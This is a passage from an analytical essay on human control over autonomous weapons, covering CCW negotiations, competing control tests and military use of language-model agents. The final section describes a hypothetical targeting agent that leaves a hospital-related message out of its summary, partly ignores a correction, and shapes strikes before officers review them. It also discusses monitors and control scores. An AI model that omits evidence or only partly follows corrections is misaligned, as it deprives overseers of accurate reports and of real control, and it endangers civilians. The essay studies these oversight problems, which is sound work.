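6. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

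The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation said Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. Both Løvold and Jurist attribute the result to Russian and American opposition. States may still produce a binding protocol under this mandate, but any member can block it, and delegates have not agreed whether the instrument should prohibit anything.

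Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the issues left over from the expert group's final week. The new mandate goes somewhat further because it calls for an instrument, but it still leaves the content of human control to a body in which the least willing government can block agreement.

### Effects and motives

The documents are good evidence that the group failed to secure specific limits that most of its members would have accepted. On 3 September Switzerland called the revised draft "a minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Norway spoke of "a razor-thin landing zone". That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Peru was still praising the requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability, although Chile had noticed that explainability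 no longer had the same status as the others. All four terms disappeared before adoption, and Switzerland, Norway, Peru and Chile joined the consensus anyway.

The legal effect was smaller, because neither the drafts nor the report is binding and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions have not changed. But it is now harder for one government to challenge another. Under the June wording, critics of a munition that adds a new type of vehicle to its target list during flight could have pointed to a clause that required human execution or approval. Now they have to argue from general humanitarian law that the commander's judgement did not cover the new target, and the munition's owner can argue that it did.

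This gives states more room to claim control while nobody makes an engagement decision. That room comes from the general wording that remains, not from expanded life-cycle duties. Several of the deleted duties would have made the institutional account easier to test. A state that had promised to record its weapon's behaviour and review every significant modification would at least have had to explain a missing record or review.

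There is much less evidence of the states' motives. The United States offered replacement wording for several paragraphs, Turkey asked for a qualifier, and India was willing to keep two of the four disputed terms, which suggests that some objectors wanted a text they could accept. But the terms were deleted even though delegates had definitions and the qualifier "adequately" available. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The group did much of the final bargaining in informal meetings, and the public debates do not establish who insisted on each deletion or what they hoped to gain.

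Russia's refusal to "negotiate" is harder to explain as a concern for legal accuracy, since the word restates no rule of humanitarian law. The refusal is good evidence that Russia did not want to be led towards a binding treaty, but it is not evidence of a plan to take people out of engagement decisions, because a government might resist a treaty for other reasons. For example, a state that expected to keep a promise of human control, but could not check whether its enemies were keeping theirs, could fear that it would be the only one bound.

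## Tests for telling real distributed control from nominal control

A state that fears being the only one bound by a rule on human control will want a test that its rivals could fail. Scholars, campaigners and diplomats have proposed about ten tests of human control since 2015. Such a test has to detect *nominal control*, an arrangement that officials call human control although it gives nobody a real ability to shape or stop the use of force.

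### Two forces with the same paperwork

An invented example, with invented figures, helps show what each test can detect. Force A and Force B buy the same radar-hunting munition. They have the same test report, legal review and training certificates, and they use the same launch form, which a planner, a lawyer and a commander must sign. Before launch, a user can set the munition's target profile, search area and operating hours. In flight, the user can change these settings or recall the munition over a data link.

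In Force A, reviewers have rejected six of the 40 target profiles that engineers proposed. Commanders cancelled 30 of the last 200 missions and narrowed another 70. In Force B, reviewers approved all 40 profiles and commanders launched all 200 missions as planned. The manufacturer locked Force B's area and time settings at 100 square kilometres and six hours. It also locked the recall setting, and nobody in the force has the code to unlock any of them.

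Every signature on Force B's forms is genuine. An inspector who saw only the file for a launched mission might not be able to tell which force had produced it.

### Tests of what a commander knows and can do

Article 36 proposed four elements of human control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the surroundings. A person should judge and act in time, with some potential to intervene later. Finally, there should be a framework of accountability that extends to the people who produce the technology and the information.

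Under the second element, different people and machines may supply the information, but Article 36 says that understanding of all three subjects must "coalesce" somewhere into an informed judgement. An organisation fails this test if its engineers know the false-match rate and its planners know the valley, but nobody knows both. To check this, an inspector needs the test data, the intelligence that the commander had, and a record of when it arrived.

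Force B's commander may know everything relevant and conclude that the area is too busy for a six-hour search, but cannot shorten the search. Article 36 holds that people need control so that they can act on their legal judgement, so Force B should fail. However, an inspector would have to look beyond the launch form to discover that the commander cannot shorten the search.

Force A is harder to assess. Article 36 admits that its four elements don't specify how much information or intervention is sufficient, so two careful inspectors could apply them to the same Force A mission and disagree. Setting a single maximum area wouldn't solve this, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

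Horowitz and Scharre built their test in 2015 from the ways in which soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons. They considered a definition impractical if it ruled out weapons that nobody finds controversial. Their test has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
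3. Designers, testers and trainers have prepared the weapon and its operators for effective control.

An operator may rely on other people's decisions without knowing everything, but not with "blind trust". A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on would fail this test. Evidence for it would include training and test records and the information that reached whoever decided.

The test is less likely to detect nominal control that armed forces already accept, because its standard comes from current practice. Horowitz and Scharre list supervised air defences among the weapons that people meaningfully control, and say these have existed for decades without raising significant questions. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to question that control. The test also doesn't specify whether control must lie with the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders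 a particular attack, or the designer. Force B could claim to pass, since trained and well-informed people signed each form. It would fail only if a "decision" requires that the person could have decided otherwise. That requirement seems right, but it isn't among the test's three components.

In September 2025 Pakistan gave the CCW's expert group a simpler test that comes closer to Force B's problem. According to 한겨레21, Pakistan separated human *judgement* from human *control*. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to carry out those judgements, through authority to start an attack, the ability to stop one in progress, or real authority to change its method or target.

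Separating judgement from control is useful because either can be missing and each requires different evidence. A commander in Force B might correctly judge that a search is unlawful but be unable to narrow it. An operator with a working abort button but only three seconds to use it may have control without judgement. An inspector can assess judgement from a commander's notes and questions, and can test control by asking the commander to halve the search area and watching what happens. In Force B, this test would reveal within minutes that the search area is locked.

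But a government could treat Pakistan's list of powers as alternatives, and might call it enough that Force B's commander has authority on paper to start an attack. 한겨레21 also counts setting a weapon's area, duration and target features as an example of control, so people can exercise control well before a strike. Judgement is harder to complete early because it includes deciding whether *this* target is lawful. Nobody in either force considers the particular radar that the munition finds, unless somebody in Force A happens to be watching through the data link.

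### Tests of the weapon and its surroundings

Weapon reviewers could ask some of these questions before a force receives the munition. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed a list of such questions for reviewers, to accompany a new legal duty to ensure human control. Reviewers apply existing law, so until that duty exists they have no specific basis for demanding answers.

Under this proposal, reviewers would work out which military objects fit a target profile and which other objects, including people, might also fit it. They would consider whether a commander can limit where and how long the weapon operates enough to evaluate each use of force it might make. They would also check what the weapon reports back, and whether a commander can deactivate it or change its settings after activation. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may have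 to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile. Article 36 wants reviewers to use technical specifications, results from realistic tests, and information about the command structure in which the weapon will operate.

Only that last kind of evidence distinguishes the two forces. A reviewer who examined only the munition would pass both, because it can be confined and recalled. Examining how Force B operates it would reveal that nobody there can do either. If the manufacturer added the lock after the review, the old approval would be misleading, but Article 36 also wants software changes reviewed. The same applies if a force connects an armed drone, previously under direct human control, to a separate computer that controls when it fires. Article 36's *A36 March GGE briefing note* (2025) similarly warned against treaty language that could imply that all of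 a weapon's functions must be in one physical unit.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers, distinguishes *control by design*, the technical features that allow people to understand a weapon and intervene, from *control in use*, what people do with those features in an operation. Force B has a munition with good control by design, at least as the engineers first built it, but almost no control in use. Engineers can supply the evidence for control by design, but an inspector needs mission logs or exercises to assess control in use.

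If control by design and control in use are both compulsory, a state can't present a well-designed weapon as proof of human control. But iPRAW's pairing of the two doesn't settle how much of each is enough, so a government could argue that excellent design makes up for having little control in use. Brazil resisted that reading in 2019, in a statement quoted in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. Brazil called the two concepts useful but said that most legal obligations concern use, "particularly … the decision to engage".

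The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC replaces general qualities with three kinds of limits. Some apply to the weapon, such as its permitted targets, area and duration. Others apply to the environment, such as exclusion zones or warnings for civilians to leave. The third kind covers how people interact with the weapon, including supervision and the ability to intervene. An inspector could check many of these limits against a map, a clock and a radio log. They work well for identifying nominal control in cases such as a munition that roams a populated province for a week.

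They show less clearly who chose the limits or whether anyone can change them. Force B's locked settings are limits on the weapon, and a government could list them as such. A hundred square kilometres may be far too large an area, but an inspector would need another standard to say so. Only the limits on interaction would clearly count against Force B.

### Rules that depend on the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula for all weapons and start from three functions of human control. It should be a *fail-safe* that stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. It should secure *accountability* by preserving the legal conditions for holding somebody responsible. It should also ensure *moral agency*, so that a person, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

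They turn these functions into if–then rules. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part assigns one of Sharkey's five levels of human involvement:

- **By default**, a person must select the target, with or without suggestions from a program (levels 1 and 2).
- **If planners already know the target**, a program may select it and a person approve it (level 3). The person then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
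- **If the weapon attacks people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians**, such as on the high seas or in a desert, level 3 is the minimum. Somebody must still be able to check whether the enemy is surrendering.
- **If the weapon only defends against incoming shells and missiles**, a supervisor with a veto may be enough (level 4).
- **If the weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm**, this counts strongly in favour of returning to levels 1 and 2.

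They consider level 5, where nobody is involved after activation, incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are strict enough that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. States would have to agree internationally on each exception to the default.

Amoroso and Tamburrini apply this to two kinds of missile. Some advanced missiles can divide a line of tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. They classify this as level 1 rather than level 5 because an operator has chosen that specific line of tanks. Britain's Brimstone missile had a mode in which it searched for targets inside a box that the operator had drawn. It could not loiter, so the operator needed good reason to think that there were targets in the box. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but still find a gap in human control, because the missile effectively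 selects what to hit.

If Brimstone fails, the radar-hunting munition surely does too, since it loiters and is not purely defensive. Force A operates it at level 4 while the data link works, and Force B operates it at level 5, so both break the rules. Force A gets no credit for its independent reviewers or cautious commanders, because the rules only separate permitted uses of weapons from forbidden ones and do not measure how conscientious a force is.

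This has advantages for a treaty, because outsiders can sometimes find out that a weapon loiters over a town, but rarely whether its reviewers were sincere. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that governments tell each other which weapons they want to exempt from the default and why. They also take up a 2013 proposal by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement. A treaty organisation could request the records if there were sufficient evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack.

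Control can formally meet the definition of a level and still be nominal. An officer who approved one of Lavender's names after 20 seconds would formally have been working at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for training, and for weapons that present their data and their reasons for recommending a target in terms people can understand. They acknowledge that these requirements are hard to meet when a shell is about to land. For such cases they suggest a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. This might help an operator notice an anomaly, but the operator would still depend on the software to assess the resemblance.

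### Tests of the organisation

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues looked for signs of control in the relationship between people and machines. They developed the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties, using driverless cars and hiring software as their examples:

1. People have explicitly defined the moral and technical conditions in which the system may operate, and it stays within them.
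2. The people and the machine have compatible representations of each other and of their task.
3. Anyone who bears responsibility has a matching ability and authority to control the system.
4. The machine's actions have explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Force B clearly lacks the third property. An inspector can make one list of the people who would have to answer for a bad strike and another of the people who could have changed the mission. For Force B, the first list has three signatories and the second is empty. The same comparison would identify Elish's moral crumple zones.

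But none of the four properties requires a decision about a particular attack. If Force A's commanders understood the munition and had real authority over its missions, Force A could satisfy all four without anyone choosing a radar to attack. A state with honest and effective institutions could pass this test even if it had removed people from engagement decisions. The first property also depends heavily on who defines the moral conditions, and for a weapon this would normally be the state that wants to use it.

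Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a broader oversight framework in 2021. It has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer that covers how people work with the technology, and a governance layer for the institutions that supervise both. An assessor looks for mechanisms in each layer before, during and after deployment, so there are nine places where a mechanism may be missing. The assessor might find, for example, that no outside body can question a commander during an operation. Most of the evidence comes from regulations and organisation charts.

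Force B can fill in the framework with the same documents as Force A. To tell the two forces apart, an assessor would have to check whether each mechanism had ever changed anything. In the framework, Verdiesen and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, so the assessor could start with the minutes of Force B's review board. If the minutes contain no questions in three years, Force B's commanders have probably had to explain little of their conduct.

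### Tests in the recent treaty drafts

The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) combined several of these ideas, including limits on the weapon and a legal assessment by a human. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it didn't clearly prohibit a weapon that inherently lacks human control. The draft set requirements for states but left unclear what would follow if a weapon made them impossible to meet, so Force B might fail the test and still keep the munition.

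The University of Nottingham's definitions from September 2026 are more technical. According to 한겨레21, a weapon is predictable if people can reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainable if they can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions. Both forces have the same munition, so they would largely pass or fail these two tests together. Traceability is different, because it requires records. If the log included the settings for each mission, Force B's would show the same area and hours 200 times in a row, whether the weapon was used over desert or suburbs. Italy's delegation called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements. The logs could also provide evidence about the people who used the weapon.

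### Which tests require a decision about the attack

The table shows whether a force can pass each test without anyone deciding on the specific attack, and whether the test would distinguish Force A from Force B.

| Test | Can a force pass without a decision about the specific attack? | Does it separate the two forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's elements (2016) | No | Yes, if inspectors check whether commanders can act on their judgement |
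| Horowitz and Scharre's components (2015) | Possibly; they leave the level of control open | Only if a decision must include the option to refuse |
| Article 36's review questions (2017) | Yes on their own, but not under the legal duty that goes with them | Yes, if reviewers examine the force as well as the munition |
| iPRAW's control by design and in use | By design, yes; in use, it depends on what the standard demands | The use half does |
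| SIPRI–ICRC limits (2020) | Not as the study intends, but a force can meet the limits on weapon and environment without one | The limits on interaction do |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules | No, except for some defensive weapons | No, because both forces fail |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties | Yes | Yes, through the match between responsibility and authority |
| Verdiesen and colleagues' framework | Yes | Only if assessors check whether the mechanisms have any effect |
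| Pakistan's division (2025) | No for judgement; people can exercise control beforehand | Yes, if control means being able to act on a negative judgement |
| December 2025 draft | Probably; a human can make the legal assessment before launch | Not reliably |
| Nottingham definitions (2026) | Yes | Only through records of settings |

Some tests can be passed only if someone has made a decision, and their results depend heavily on how large an attack can be. Under Article 36's elements, a commander who narrows a search to one surveyed valley may have decided on the attack, even though nobody has chosen the radar as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would usually require more.

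The two columns of answers differ because the tests address different worries about distributed control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' test can establish that people in Force A really control their missions, which answers the complaint that their control is nominal. It cannot answer the complaint that earlier decisions have replaced the decision to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules address that complaint directly, but they do not distinguish an institution that exercises careful control from one whose control is nominal. A treaty that adopted only one of these tests would leave the other problem unsolved.

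### What refusals can prove

Refusal rates are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Engineers learn what reviewers reject and stop proposing it, so a strict review board may refuse less as its influence grows. After ten years, its record could look like Force B's, even though the complete lack of refusals is Force B's most suspicious feature.

A record of approvals is even harder to interpret when there have been few reviews. Suppose a conscientious reviewer would reject one target profile in twenty. The chance that this reviewer would approve every profile is 60% for ten profiles and 13% for 40. An inspector would have to see 59 approvals in a row before the chance fell below 5%, and few states are likely to have that many profiles. By 2023, the Pentagon's senior reviews apparently had no refusal rate because there had been no weapons to review.

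Missions give better statistics because there are more of them. If one mission in twenty deserved cancellation, independently of the others, the chance of a careful commander launching 200 in a row would be less than 1 in 25,000. Force B could reply that its planners remove the bad missions earlier. That is possible, and the inspector could ask to see the missions they removed.

A high refusal rate can also be worthless. Suppose that eight of the 40 profiles have serious faults. A skilled reviewer might reject six profiles, all of them faulty, while a reviewer who rejected six at random would catch 1.2 faulty ones on average. Both would have a refusal rate of 15%. If 15% became the accepted sign of real control, Force B could order its reviewers to meet it.

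Testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known would be more informative. An inspector could slip in ten deliberately faulty profiles and ten sound ones. If Force A rejects eight of the faulty profiles and one of the sound ones, its reviewers can evidently tell them apart. If Force B approves all 20, its reviewers either can't or don't. The sound profiles are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would also catch every fault. However, reviewers may recognise a planted file, and the inspector can plant only the kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

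Whether refusals stand also matters, since a superior may overturn every one. The Brimstone missile is a rare case with a public history. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an earlier version, which could work only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. The rules kept the weapon out of the campaign and led engineers to change it, which is better evidence of institutional control than any number of signatures. The case also partly supports the critics, because the change gave the choice of target back to a person.

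### What review time and counterfactual questions can prove

Spending too little time on a decision can show that human control was nominal, but spending longer doesn't prove that control was real. A lawyer who approves a 300-page test report after 25 minutes has not read it, and one who takes a week may not have read it either. For a ship's gun that has six seconds to fire, this test applies to the time people spent setting the gun's limits.

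Averages can hide the difference too. Reviewers in both forces might spend an average of three hours on a profile. In Force A, reviews could take anywhere from 20 minutes for a minor update to two days for a new type of target, while in Force B every review might take three hours because that is the length of the meeting. Reviewers who spend more time on harder cases are at least responding to the details of each case, which is weak evidence of judgement but better evidence than the average. Once a force knows that inspectors look for this variation, it can also produce it for their benefit.

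Refusal rates and review times describe what people did, but control depends partly on what they could and would have done in other circumstances. A commander who launched 200 sound missions without cancelling any may have been in full control throughout. The tracking condition therefore relies on counterfactual questions, such as whether the commander would have cancelled the mission if a field hospital had stood beside the search area, or whether the reviewer would have rejected the profile if its false-match rate had been ten times higher.

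These questions cover both whether a commander *could* have cancelled and whether the commander *would* have, which need different evidence. An inspector can establish the first fairly easily by asking for a demonstration on the actual equipment, a test Force B fails immediately. The second is much harder to establish. The commander has every reason to say yes and may sincerely believe it, but formal authority to cancel means little if the last officer who used it lost a promotion.

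Exercises can provide an estimate. An inspector might give commanders 20 pairs of mission files, identical except that the second file in each pair shows a hospital close to the search area. Suppose Force A's commanders approve all the original missions but narrow or cancel 17 of the 20 with a hospital. The hospital clearly influences their decisions. If Force B's commanders approve all 40 missions, either the hospital doesn't influence them or they have learned that objecting is pointless.

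A force that runs its own exercises can choose easy facts to vary. Commanders who protect a hospital in an exercise may behave differently when their own troops are under fire. The results apply to the people who took part and the software they used, so a force that replaced either would have to repeat the exercise. An exercise in which commanders approve missions can't show what anyone would do about a hospital that opens after launch. To test that, the inspector would have to launch the munition over a test range, change the facts while it was searching, and see whether anyone noticed in time.

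## Distributed control over language-model agents in military use

Engineers have written down which emissions the radar-hunting munition should attack, so inspectors can test it on a range. A large language model, the general-purpose software behind chatbots, has no such list. It learns from huge amounts of text how to answer questions and carry out instructions. An *agent* runs the model in a loop. The model breaks a task into steps, calls a tool such as a database search or a drone's controls, reads the result and picks the next step. It may also pass parts of the task to other software.

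In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It is less clear what American forces already use. Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, has a language model at its core. But the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language, and Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to build it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the official position that humans make the final decisions.

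### What changes when the system is an agent

Engineers shape a model's behaviour through training, so they cannot point to the line of code that makes it refuse a request. They learn what it does by testing it on sample tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Training can evidently produce a limit that blocks legitimate work, and presumably it can also leave out a limit that is needed.

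The task can also be open-ended, as in Davidovic's example of a commander who tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent sets its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. It may also adjust its confidence threshold. For example, if its memory contains a case in which tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a lower level of confidence the next time. Engineers set this threshold for the radar-hunting munition and lawyers reviewed it, but an agent's threshold can shift from one day to the next without any software change that would prompt a new review.

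Davidovic therefore rejects the design-stage account for language-model agents. Developers' intentions are too far removed from the outcome to explain it, because the agent reinterprets the task several times in between.

An agent can also shape an attack long before anyone selects a weapon. If it treats two reports of a lorry as one, or leaves a report out of a summary, it has determined part of the attack before an officer sees a target. Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, describe the arrival of commercial language models on military networks as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority.

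### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI accepted

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept these two prohibitions. Hegseth's January strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every departmental contract for AI services within 180 days.

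Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave different reasons for the two refusals. The company considered mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, an objection that might no longer apply as models improve.

Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February that their concerns were understandable, but the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress had created for products an adversary might sabotage.

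The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a role in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic said its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decision-making. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse an arrangement in which a supplier had to approve exceptions during a battle, because the supplier's staff would be making something close to an engagement decision without a commander's information or responsibility.

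Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's response. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. But a model can refuse a task without any action by the company, so the majority's concern isn't groundless.

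On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and accepted use of its technology for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines, one of which rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it quotes is narrower. Under it, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

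Few such cases are easy to name. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgement*, and American diplomats have rejected the term "human control". The clearest candidate is the 1987 law that requires an affirmative human decision before ballistic missile defences use lethal force. The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of the agreement's vagueness, and OpenAI then negotiated additions. The wording it published on 2 March concerned surveillance, not weapons.

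### What each limit would stop

A supplier that sets safeguards, usage policies and deployment limits is claiming control at the design stage, because it sets them before anyone plans a mission. A promise to use the model lawfully and follow existing policy is a claim to institutional control, because it relies on the department's own rules and officers.

| Limit | What it would stop | Who could change it | Who could check it |
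|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Requests that the model has learned to refuse, with errors in both directions | The supplier, by training a replacement | The Pentagon and cloud providers, which test each new Claude model before operational use |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Nothing by technical means; a breach gives Anthropic grounds for complaint | Anthropic and the customers who agree to it | The Pentagon, since Anthropic cannot see its prompts |
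| OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | A model running on board a weapon | Both parties, by a new agreement | OpenAI, which runs the safety software there |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Requests that they recognise as forbidden | OpenAI | OpenAI, including its security-cleared staff |
| Lawful use and existing policy | Whatever law or policy already forbids | Congress for statutes, the Pentagon for its policies | Mainly the Pentagon's own lawyers and reviewers |

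OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, so a cloud-only contract rules them out. This is reasonable for a munition that has to fly through jamming, but an agent in a data centre can choose the munition's targets before launch, or send it new ones while the link works. OpenAI's classifiers might catch such a request, and the company says it keeps full discretion over those classifiers. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that would not reverse a strike that had already happened.

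Anthropic had less technical control than either side's rhetoric suggested. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A supplier in that position can refuse to sell a model for a particular use, but it can't tell whether the customer has kept to the agreed uses.

The best case for relying on institutions is democratic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. But ASIS International points out that the department could change its policies to allow fully autonomous weapons. It quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks legislation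 from Congress would have made Anthropic far more comfortable selling to the military.

OpenAI says it has guarded against this because its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But in the extract it published, only the sentence about testing gives a date, that of the 2023 directive. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever the policy is at the time.

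Hegseth's strategy increases the pressure on those policies. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and its guidance to officials is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements, although the strategy does not mention the directive. Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

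Both companies' limits also depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which Tan notes nobody can agree on. On an ordinary reading, neither limit covers an agent that proposes strikes for a person to approve. The public dispute was about removing the last human decision, but an agent can do much of its work on a target before that decision.

### A target list that an officer approves

Suppose that a commander tells an agent to find an enemy brigade's fuel supplies in a river valley and plan strikes for that night. The agent searches intercepted messages, requests drone footage and runs the images through recognition software. It starts with 2,000 objects, drops 1,960 and proposes 40 strikes, each with a munition, a time and a summary of the evidence. A major spends five minutes on each proposal, compared with the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender, then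 rejects four and approves 36. The figures for the agent and the major are invented.

The arrangement passes the control half of Pakistan's test because the major has real authority to stop any strike and has used it four times. It is less certain that the arrangement passes the judgement half, because the major can assess whether a target is lawful only from the evidence the agent passed on.

Davidovic's test gives a different answer, because it requires human judgement to form a real part of the explanation for what happened. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi that video supports. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains it. In the valley case, suppose that the agent found a message saying that one fuel tank supplies a hospital's generator and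 left it out of the summary. If the major then approves the strike in good faith, that approval is not enough to meet Davidovic's test.

An inspector could make this test more precise by changing one part of the process at a time. Suppose another major would have approved 35 of the same 36 strikes, but a second run of the agent on the same data would have reproduced only 24 of the 40 entries on its list. The agent then has much more influence than the major over which objects the force hits. But if the commander had asked for artillery instead of fuel, the whole list would have changed. Davidovic accepts that the intentions behind a mission are one of the two main causes of a strike, but replies that the agent processes those intentions too. That reply goes too far here, because the commander's choice explains why the force attacked fuel at all, though not why it attacked this particular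 fuel tank.

Davidovic's test also has the awkward consequence that human control would look weakest when the agent worked best. If every entry on the list were lawful and well chosen, any competent major would approve all 40, and the major's judgement would explain very little. To find out whether the major had control, the inspector would need to know what the major would have done with a bad entry.

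Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring control continuously. Sahoo scores six aspects of it from 0 to 1, including whether the agent interprets an order as its operator meant it, how far a correction changes its behaviour, and how much irreversible action it may still take. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

**control quality = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)**

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, people monitor it more closely. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 the limits are tighter.

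Suppose the major tells the agent to remove every target near a clinic. Ten strikes should go, but the agent removes four and keeps six by measuring the distance from the clinic's far gate. It has made 0.4 of the intended change. Sahoo requires at least 0.6 for a moderate correction and 0.9 for a large one, and dividing by the requirement gives the score:

- **If the correction is moderate:** 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, so the agent continues under closer monitoring.
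- **If the correction is large:** 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44, so the agent may take only reversible actions.

This assumes the other five scores are higher. The result depends on whether somebody classifies an order about a clinic as moderate or large, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether the agent is under control. Sahoo's invented scenario has the same feature. A surveillance drone carries out 40% of a correction and scores 0.67, but a different measurement, of the gap between the agents' beliefs and the operator's, triggers the restriction.

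The three tests give different results because one measures the major's power to refuse, another the major's influence on the outcome, and the third the agent's response to orders. A force could improve its results on all three by having analysts search for evidence against each entry without relying on the agent's summary. At half an hour per entry, ten analysts could check 40 strikes in two hours. Davidovic considers real-time human oversight of such agents impossible because they process so much data. That seems too pessimistic for a list of 40 strikes. But for 4,000 strikes, the same analysts would need 200 hours, and a force that uses an agent for its speed is unlikely to wait that long.

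The force could assign other agents to do the checking. Davidovic objects that people would then be judging whether the checkers work properly, not whether a target is lawful. But Davidovic also thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic and advises governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can have no effect. The other recommendations are better testing, technical guardrails and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. A state that took only the advice to rely less on human judgement could use it to justify removing the major.

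### Whether an agent is easier to audit than a human staff

The opposing view is that such agents could give people more control than they have over a human staff. An agent's operators can record what it does, restrict the tools it uses and run it again with one fact changed. A staff planning meeting can't be rerun this way, and reconstructing it is harder because officers forget things, settle matters in conversation and tend to remember their own part favorably.

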